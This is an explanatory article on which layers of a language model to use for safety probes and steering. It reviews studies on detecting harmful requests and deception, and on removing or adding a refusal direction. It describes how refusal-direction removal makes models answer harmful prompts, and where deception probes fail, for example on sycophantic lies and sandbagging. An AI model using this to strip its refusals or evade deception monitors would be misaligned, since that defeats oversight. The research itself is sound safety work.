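# Where in a Network's Depth to Place Safety Monitors and Safety Interventions

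## What does it mean to monitor or change a model at a given depth?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works out each next piece by passing the text so far through a stack of processing steps called layers. Between layers, the text exists only as lists of numbers. A monitor is a small classifier that reads those numbers while the model runs to detect, for example, whether a user is asking for help with something dangerous or whether the answer in progress is deceptive. An intervention changes the numbers while the model runs, so that the model refuses a request it would otherwise have answered, or stops refusing one. Researchers usually call this steering.

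Monitoring a model and changing it both require choosing a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its 70-billion-parameter relative has 80 (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets). One layer may not serve both purposes well. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that the best layers for the two differed in the smaller Llama. Most experiments that make this comparison directly used open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, while the evidence from production systems covers only detection.

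Developers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal, so internal monitors now matter more.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 numbers, and it keeps that length all the way through. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. In the notation of Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*:

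h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, h_0 is the token's starting vector, and block_l is what layer l computes. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its value at a given layer and token an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and starts again.

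In each block, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called the MLP processes the current token alone. Because of attention, the activation at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request, which is why many detectors read it.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. Every later layer can therefore read, transform or amplify what an early layer writes (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026, *From Detection to Refusal*), unless a component in between removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read, so a signal that a detector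 finds at layer 10 may be gone by layer 30.

The same arithmetic explains what happens when somebody interferes. Suppose an engineer adds a vector d to the stream after layer l. The next layer then produces

h_(l+1) = h_l + d + block_(l+1)(h_l + d)

The added vector d stays in the sum unchanged, but it also alters what layer l+1 computes, which alters what layer l+2 computes, and so on through the remaining layers. If the engineer adds d after the final layer, no later layers process it, so it can only shift the output scores directly.

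A detector faces the opposite constraint, because at layer l it can use only what the layers up to l have computed. This gives some reason, before any experiment, to place detectors late and interventions earlier. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered at layer 40 for this reason, since half the network remained to act on the change. But counting the layers before and after a point does not determine the best placement, because an intervention can come before the model has computed the property the engineer wants to change, and a late detector can miss information that intervening layers have overwritten.

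### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

A high score counts as evidence that the property is present. The weight vector w has the same number of entries as h, so it defines a direction in activation space. The score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

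Researchers commonly find w by logistic regression or by difference of means. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two classes of labelled examples as well as possible. Difference of means needs no such search, because w is the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average activation of the harmless ones.

In a toy example where each activation has only two numbers, two harmful requests have activations (5, 4) and (3, 6), which average (4, 5), and two harmless ones have (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference of means is w = (3, 4), so w·h is 31 and 33 for the harmful requests and 6 and 8 for the harmless ones. Setting b to −19.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. The harmful requests then score 11.5 and 13.5, and the harmless ones −13.5 and −11.5.

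On real data, logistic regression will generally return a different w, because it can use any feature that helps separate the training examples, while the difference of means uses only the averages. Two quite different directions can classify equally well, so good accuracy doesn't establish which one to steer with. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied the errors that models make on medical questions and found that trained probes and mean-based vectors pointed in clearly different directions but distinguished three kinds of error with almost the same accuracy, 51.2 and 51.5 percent. Both accuracies were modest, compared with about 35 percent for a random control.

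A linear probe scores one activation at a time, but a message has many tokens, so researchers read only the last token, average over all of them, or train extra weights that set how much each token counts. Bajwa and Poesio tried all three options and found that the best depended on the behavior and the data. Any claim that a property is easiest to read at a particular layer also depends on this choice.

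The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests 3, 1 and −1, and three harmless ones −0.5, −2 and −3. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, all except −1 against −0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

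AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probe's AUROC unchanged, but a monitor that raised an alarm for any score above zero would then flag all six requests. Whoever deploys a probe still has to choose a suitable threshold, even if its AUROC is good.

### The logit lens

There is also a way to read a layer without training anything. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from taking the vector at a middle layer and applying the model's own output matrix to it, as if that layer were the last:

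scores = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l)

The logit lens takes the activations at a given layer and applies LayerNorm, the rescaling step that normally comes just before the output matrix, and then the output matrix W_U. This produces logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. They show which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

Billa applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, using simple prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". In all five families of prompts, the right answer never ranked first at layers 0 to 15, then emerged sharply between layers 18 and 24. A trained nonlinear probe could recover the answer much earlier in some cases, such as sequences like the days of the week, where its accuracy had passed 90 percent by layer 5. On the geography prompts, the nonlinear probe reached 100 percent accuracy at its best layer,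 while the logit lens reached 28 percent.

So the logit lens measures how much of a layer's information is already in a form the output matrix can use, not how much information the layer holds. It also has a known technical flaw, which is that it rescales middle layers using a step fitted to the last layer. When Billa checked a corrected version, the answers emerged two to five layers earlier, but still well after the nonlinear probe had detected them.

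### Adding a direction and removing one

Researchers have two basic ways to change an activation. One is to add a vector:

h becomes h + αv

The vector v is a direction that stands for some property, very often a difference of means, and the number α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. The alternative is to remove a direction. For a vector v of length 1,

h becomes h − (v·h)v

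The product v·h measures how much of the direction the activation contains, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

In the toy case, the difference of means (3, 4) has length 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5v to the harmless average (1, 1) gives the harmful average (4, 5). Removing v from either average gives (0.16, −0.12), so a difference-of-means probe can no longer distinguish the two classes. Unlike removal, addition moves every activation by the same amount.

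*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, and removing it as evidence on whether it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, for instance if a model has several independent routes to refusal.

Addition and removal also tend to differ in how much of the network they touch. Addition often happens at a single layer, though commonly at every token. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated each direction at the last token of the prompt and then added it at all token positions. For removal, *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes selecting one direction from candidates at different layers and then removing it at every token and across all layers. When a paper reports a "best layer"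 for removal, it may therefore mean the layer the direction came from, not the layer where the intervention took place.

A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. Bajwa and Poesio found that text often lost coherence when the push was strong, so a change in the output does not by itself show that the chosen direction mattered. The standard control is to repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector has the same effect, the chosen direction was irrelevant.

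In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), difference-of-means vectors shifted behavior toward the target by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length produced shifts near zero. Two stricter controls also produced shifts near zero. One used the same examples and method but shuffled the labels before computing the vector, and the other matched the amount of disruption on unrelated prompts.

Other results are less clear. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured an effect of 0.544 for the vector built for the task in a Qwen model (Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba), against 0.175 for a random vector. The task vector passes the usual test of beating a random vector, but a vector built for a different task, rescaled to the same length, scored 0.665. The random-vector control rules out only the size of the change as the explanation. A researcher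 who wants to say that a vector represents honesty in particular also needs to try vectors that represent something else.

### Comparing depths across models

Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer number means little on its own. Layer 24 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but only three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Depth is therefore usually given as relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 12 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.375.

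The conversion can reverse a comparison. Bajwa and Poesio read deception at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and they set this beside an earlier probe that read it at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. By layer number the larger model's probe sits later. By relative depth it sits earlier, at 0.275 against 0.375. (A smaller nuisance is that some papers call the first layer 0 and others call it 1.)

Relative depth puts models on one scale, but two models may do different work at the same relative depth. The medical study mentioned above looked for the layer at which each of its three kinds of error was easiest to detect. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 17, 15 and 17 of 32, all close to the middle. In Qwen2.5-7B, they were layers 24, 9 and 5 of 28, or relative depths of 0.86, 0.32 and 0.18, so a monitor placed at the middle based on the Llama result would have missed all three peaks. A direction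 found in one of these models also cannot be used directly in the other, because an activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama and 3,584 in Qwen.

### Present, used, controllable

Much of the confusion about where to place monitors and interventions comes from failing to distinguish three claims about a property such as the harmfulness of a request. The property is present at a layer if a probe can read it there. The model uses the property if its later computation depends on it. The property is controllable at a layer if changing it there changes the output in the intended way. An intervention needs the property to be controllable, while a monitor strictly needs it only to be present. However, a probe that has learned an accidental correlate of harmfulness will fail when that correlate goes away.

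Presence is by far the easiest of these to establish, and it implies neither of the others. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes properties that can be read from a model's activations but may be epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no causal effect on what the model does. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which presence gave no indication of the depth at which intervening would have the most effect. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe for the distinction between vision and language was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, while the effect of intervening was concentrated around layer 5.

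To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and found that most of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers. The paper used a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many simpler components) to break the probe down into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random features.

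An intervention can also control a model's output by changing something the model does not normally use, so a successful intervention can be mistaken for proof of understanding. The steering vectors in the Qwen experiment were much larger than any change that occurs in the model's activations during ordinary operation. Shrinking the vector to that natural size reduced its effect from 0.544 to less than 0.01. The full-size vector may have changed the output by pushing the model into a state it never reaches by itself. If so, the experiment shows where a strong push works but not where the model normally makes the decision.

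## At which depths can harmful requests and deception be detected?

Linear probes can detect harmful requests at almost any depth if the test prompts resemble the training prompts. On new prompt sets, their scores often drop sharply at all depths. Deception is harder to detect in the first layers, and most probes for it are placed between 25 and 70 percent of the way through the model. Within that range, the kind of lie usually affects detection more than the choice of layer does.

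### Requests, answers and intentions

A person can usually tell from the text alone whether a request or an answer is harmful, but not whether a model intended to deceive. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a reader can't tell whether it made a mistake or contradicted information it had. Researchers therefore have to label lies indirectly. Some instruct a model to lie. Others ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure, and count a changed answer as a lie, though neither method shows that the model intended to mislead anyone.

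The evidence on intent is therefore the weakest, and its scores range from perfect to well below chance depending on the kind of lie. Few layer comparisons include harmful answers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic built probes to keep models from giving out bioweapons instructions, but the probes read only the user's prompt. This is a sensible way to save compute, since prompts make up most of the tokens that a model processes, but the results provide little evidence about catching a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking prompt.

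### Harmful requests

The idea that harmful requests can be detected in a model's very early layers goes back to Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They trained simple classifiers on the last token's activation at every layer, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80 percent after it and passed 95 percent within a few more layers.

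A harder version of the test added jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. A linear classifier on Llama-2-70B sorted prompts into harmful, normal and jailbreak with 97 percent accuracy by the third of the model's 80 layers. In the simpler two-way test, models without safety training gave about the same results as models with it. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts from their general training text and apply them in the early layers.

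They took the near-chance accuracy before the first layer as evidence that the classifiers were not simply overfitting. This control is weaker than it looks. At that point, the activation at the last token contains nothing about the earlier tokens, and in a chat format the last token is the same for every prompt, so no classifier could beat chance. The first layer's attention then adds information about the earlier tokens, so a classifier that relied only on vocabulary would show the same jump in accuracy.

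*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this success comes from such shortcuts. Its probes mostly read the last token at the last layer, in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. They were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the training collections. But a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and uses no language model, mostly exceeded 95 percent on the same kind of test.

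They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AdvBench (a standard collection of harmful instructions) and Alpaca (a collection of ordinary ones), flagged 79 percent of the harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites so that they were no longer worded like AdvBench prompts, the figure fell to 4 percent. The probe had mostly learned how AdvBench prompts are worded. Individual words also mattered. The false alarm rate was 40 to 80 percent on safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

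Snapshots released from throughout the training of Olmo 3, an open model, show that a probe can score well from vocabulary alone. In the finished 7-billion-parameter version, a difference-of-means direction for harmfulness separates harmful prompts from harmless ones best at layer 15 of 32, a relative depth of 0.47. But directions from that layer score around 0.9 or higher even in the earliest snapshots, when the network's weights are still close to random and it has learned almost nothing. Rewriting the test prompts in different words cuts the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The finished model's scores stay high after the rewrite, so its directions detect something beyond the original words.

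The results on entirely new collections are worse. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B probe on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, a collection of harmful prompts. At a fixed threshold, the probe flagged only 42 percent of AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts. If the new data simply lowered every score, a lower threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy. That may be part of what happened, because the same probe flagged just 14 percent of Dolly, a new collection of harmless prompts.

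The threshold can't be the whole explanation. A Gemma-3-27B probe trained on a different set of harmful prompts flagged 10 percent of the harmless prompts in Dolly and none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A probe that flags harmless prompts more often than harmful ones has a problem with its direction as well as its threshold.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time on every dataset tested. This doesn't quite show that the probes missed information available to them, because a direct question makes the model compute the answer, which it may not do when it is only reading a request.

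More varied training data seem to help. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about bioweapons, and disguised many of them with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates. The harmful test set combined about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, some in disguises absent from training, with 2,500 prompts that human attackers had successfully used against other Anthropic models. Many of the harmless test prompts looked alarming. On a version of AUROC that counts only false alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, the best probes performed somewhere between separate classifiers that used 2 and 9 percent as much compute as the monitored model. The probes therefore still worked when the disguises changed, but the study covered only bioweapons, and nobody had yet attacked the probes themselves.

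### High-stakes situations

A conversation can be dangerous without a harmful request, as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice in an emergency. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for any exchange that could lead to significant harm. They trained a probe on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 0.39, using about 8,000 synthetic messages from GPT-4o. They tested it on six outside datasets, including doctors' notes, social media posts about mental health and prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior.

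The probe's average AUROC on these collections was 0.916, one of the better results for a probe tested on data from outside its training set. Word counts don't explain this result, because a classifier that used only word statistics did far worse on the outside collections, even though a similar one sorted 89 percent of the training messages correctly. Results were similar in smaller models, at 0.913 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 in Llama-3.1-8B.

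With an average AUROC of 0.916, the probe still makes many errors. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of low-stakes messages, it caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones, compared with 55 percent for the best language model McKenzie and colleagues used as a monitor. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". Putting a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona lowered the probe's score.

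Performance also varied between collections. Two of the six, the red-teaming prompts and the mental health posts, were not used to develop the probe. It beat every comparison model except Llama-3.3-70B on the red-teaming prompts but lost to nearly all of them on the mental health posts, for reasons McKenzie and colleagues could not explain. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. Human reviewers agreed with those labels 87 percent of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

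Researchers chose layer 31 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, but they used only GPT-4o's synthetic messages. Layer 31 was therefore a good choice for those messages, but it is unknown whether another layer would have done better on the doctors' notes.

### Deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for much of the later work on lies. Bajwa and Poesio compared their own probe with the one from this paper, which reads layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. That probe was a logistic regression trained on factual claims. The researchers tested it in scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, in which it played a role, covered up insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test). In one variant, they added a question about whether the last response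 was deceptive and read the activations there. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), this variant separated deceptive answers from controls almost perfectly.

Probe accuracy varies with depth differently for deception than for harmful requests. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) probed Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for deceptive arguments that the models had generated. Accuracy was close to 50 percent in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. Probes did no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion and passed 90 percent on versions trained to reason step by step.

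In another experiment on a model of the same size, *Rift* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-1.5B at 70 percent of its depth. The probe was trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on the other two, whichever subject it was trained on. But every deceptive example used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize it. Changing the subject tests whether the probe relies on topic words, but not whether it relies on phrasing. Boxo and colleagues found nothing in models this small, so the template is the more likely explanation.

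In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of lie instead. They chose layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 0.41, because probes there transferred best between different kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and judgments about right and wrong. Probes scored above 0.95 on held-out statements of the kind they were trained on, and generally did well on the other kinds too. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world.

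The same probes almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions neutrally, then repeated them in the voice of an expert who believed a particular answer, and looked for cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. The probes scored just as poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. That labelling is debatable, but sycophancy is a more straightforward case, and a dishonesty monitor that misses it has a serious gap.

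A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did about as well on each kind as the best specialized probe, so the failure does not show that layer 33 lacked the information. But training such a probe requires examples of each kind, and the lies that most worry safety researchers are ones that nobody has yet seen.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same thing with the scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They used layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a relative depth of 0.47, because Ying and colleagues had found that it transferred best in that model. A probe trained on role-playing lies scored 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 on its reports about such trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained at the same layer on the test scenarios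 themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

To find out what had gone wrong, they broke the role-playing activations down into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small set that would transfer to sandbagging. About 14 were enough to raise the sandbagging score from 0.606 to 0.832, even though the probe still learned its weights only from role-playing. The search used labelled sandbagging examples, so a real monitor could not repeat it for an unknown kind of lie. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without seeing any sandbagging, the score reached only 0.662. The ordinary probe had relied on features specific to role-playing, and moving it to another layer would not necessarily have fixed that.

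### The plateau

If so many different layers work, the score ought to be fairly flat across much of the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured this at ten depths in three models. They tested three properties: whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model can find the correct answer to a question. The AUROCs for truthfulness, at eight of the ten depths, were:

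| Relative depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 0.75 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

Scores climb steeply at first and then level off. From three eighths of the depth upwards, no property's score varied by more than 0.04 in any model. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar pattern for bioweapons prompts in early experiments in 2025, where probe quality "remained consistently high right up until the final layer". A plausible reason is that what a middle layer writes to the residual stream is often still readable near the end of the network.

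On a plateau like this, chance can decide which layer scores highest. Suppose ten layers all had a true AUROC of 0.960 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.004, roughly what the published interval for Llama implies. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 0.966, and any of the layers could produce it. In practice the errors tend to be correlated because every layer is tested on the same examples, so the effect is smaller. Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of about 0.44 before running the sweep. The largest gap between that layer and the best one was 0.006 across all properties and models, and the 95 percent intervals overlapped in every case.

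Small changes in procedure changed which layer scored highest. For sentiment in Llama, layer 14 scored highest at first, but when Sadeghi and Becker selected the probe on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other, layer 16 moved ahead by 0.002. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 after an early round of cross-validation, and a later round put layer 30 first. Different teams chose layers 22, 31 and 33 in Llama-3.3-70B, but they had different targets, different training data and, quite possibly, a broad range of layers that performed about equally well. Their choices therefore may not reflect a disagreement about where safety-relevant information sits.

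The plateau does not extend to the earliest layers, where truthfulness scores were as much as 0.15 below their peak. Scores also commonly decline somewhat near the final layers. Ying and colleagues found that transfer between kinds of statement peaked at intermediate layers in all the model families they tested. The best layer was the same before and after chat training, but scores fell more in later layers before chat training than after it. The sweep by Sadeghi and Becker did not cover harmful requests or deception, and it took its training and test examples from the same collections.

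### When the data change

Moving a monitor by a few layers therefore makes little difference to detection on familiar data, but the choice of layer can matter on new data, sometimes by a wide margin.

Wang and colleagues tested probes for harmful requests at the first, middle and last layers of three models. On familiar prompts, the middle layer scored highest in every model, but led the last layer by at most 0.3 percentage points. On AdvBench, which the probes had not been trained on, the middle layer flagged 38 percent of prompts in Gemma-3-4B against 34 percent for the last layer, and 46 against 43 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer did better, flagging 42 percent against 32 percent for the middle layer. AdvBench has roughly 500 prompts, so chance could account for the gaps in Gemma and Qwen but probably not for the one in Llama. Even the best of the three layers missed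 more than half of the harmful requests in every model.

For deception, which layer works better depends on the kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues probed Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at relative depths of 0.20 and 0.66. They took the shallower depth from an earlier benchmark and chose the deeper one to match the middle-layer peak that Boxo and colleagues had reported. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of ordinary lies, and the test data covered four quite different kinds. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe, followed by a ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on half of the test collection.

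| What the model lies about | Probe at 0.20 | Probe at 0.66 | Ceiling at 0.20 | Ceiling at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as whether it is human, in a persuasion game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers to biosecurity and cybersecurity questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

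The deeper layer did better on the persuasion game and the secret about gender, and much worse on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies in harmful contexts come with surface cues that later layers remove. But on those same questions, the ceiling rose slightly with depth, from 0.75 to 0.82, while the ordinary probe fell from 0.64 to 0.31. This suggests a different explanation, that the deeper layer held at least as much usable information but the direction learned from ordinary lies detected it poorly. The comparison is not exact, because the ceiling probes read the activations after an added question about deception. With only two depths and no significance tests, the smaller differences in the table may also be noise.

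In the last row, strangely, the probe consistently ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies at both depths. It did find a signal, since reversing its output would turn the AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87. But an operator could exploit this only if they knew in advance that the next lie would be a denial of hazardous knowledge and not, say, a claim to be human.

Training on more varied lies did not solve the problem here. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and another on all three, but the combined probe was not the best choice for any test collection. Joint training succeeded in the work of Ying and colleagues, but their mixture contained examples of every kind of lie in the test, whereas DolusChat contains nothing much like a model denying that it knows how to make a weapon.

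Some newer detectors read several depths instead of one. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), designed to detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words, read six layers between 0.3 and 0.9 of the network's depth. This protects against a poor choice of layer, but each probe still learns its direction from the lies the researchers could collect.

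## At which depths can refusal and honesty be changed?

Researchers have changed whether a model refuses by intervening between about one quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. These interventions tend to work best before or near the middle. Late layers shape the wording of a refusal, but intervening there often garbles the text. The evidence on honesty is more limited and suggests that interventions work in roughly the same early and middle layers.

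### A single direction for refusal

Most work on controlling refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless ones.

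To find the refusal direction, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at every layer and at several of the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. With five token positions, an 80-layer model yields 400 candidate directions. They tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal, provided that it also induced refusal when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They therefore chose the direction for its effect on behavior, regardless of how well it separated the two kinds of request.

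The selected directions came from depths ranging from layer 21 of 80 in one model (0.26) to layer 62 of 80 in another (0.78), with most near the middle. The upper limit is partly due to the selection rule, which excluded the last fifth of the layers.

Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer, so the removal results give little information about where in the network refusal happens. The addition results are more informative, because adding the direction only at the layer it came from was enough to induce refusal.

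Removal can also work at a single layer. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared removal at every layer with a variant that changes only one layer. The variant sets the activation's component along the direction to its average value for harmless requests, rather than to zero. The table gives the share of harmful test prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Removal at every layer | Replacement at one layer |
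|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 57% |

In two of the smaller models, changing one layer had more effect than changing every layer, but in the largest Qwen model it had much less. The number of layers can't fully explain these results, because the two methods also replace the removed component with different things.

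These figures come from a deliberately difficult test, in which a system prompt made the model refuse everything while the researchers were choosing a direction. Under that prompt, a method that looks for refusals in the output can't tell which candidate direction is better. COSMIC instead compares activations at the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. It picks the candidate that makes activations for harmful prompts most similar to those for harmless ones, and vice versa. The success rates stayed within two percentage points of those from the ordinary test. However, Siu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate which layers directly cause refusal.

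A small replication on Llama-3.1-8B looked at how much any one layer matters. In *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, layer 12 of 32 had the strongest effect when the author intervened on one layer at a time. Removing its direction everywhere led the model to answer 97 of 100 harmful prompts. Removing each layer's own direction from that layer also gave 97, and doing the same while leaving layer 12 untouched gave 98. (Keyword matching decided what counted as a refusal, and the few remaining "refusals" turned out to be errors in the matching.)

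The post concludes that refusal is spread redundantly across layers, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that intervening at layer 12 is unnecessary. Layer 13 receives nearly everything that layer 12 passes on, so an intervention at layer 13 can remove whatever was left in place at layer 12. A stronger test of redundancy would skip a whole block of neighboring layers.

### Different parts of refusal at different depths

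Refusals made for different reasons have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

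Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for a difference in depth between refusal of harmful requests and refusal of questions about the model itself, such as a request to reveal its system prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 250 features most closely associated with each kind of refusal, then switched those features off at one layer at a time. GPT-4o-mini rated the model's compliance from 0 to 5, and the table gives the change in that rating.

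| Layer | Relative depth | Harmful-content features off, harmful requests | Self-reference features off, questions about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | 0.48 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | 0.74 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

The harmful-content component had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear effect from layer 20 on, while the self-reference component already had some effect at layer 9. Khindkar and Povarova take this as evidence of two separate mechanisms, but each test used only 10 to 20 prompts. The 95 percent interval for harmful requests at layer 20 was wide but excluded zero (0.30 to 1.50). The interval for questions about the model included zero (−0.15 to 0.55), so the claim that the self-reference component starts earlier is quite tentative.

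Switching off the harmful-content features at layer 31 also raised compliance with questions about the model, by 0.65. The remaining refusals had fewer sentences like "I cannot provide instructions" and more impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. The late layers may handle phrasing that both kinds of refusal share.

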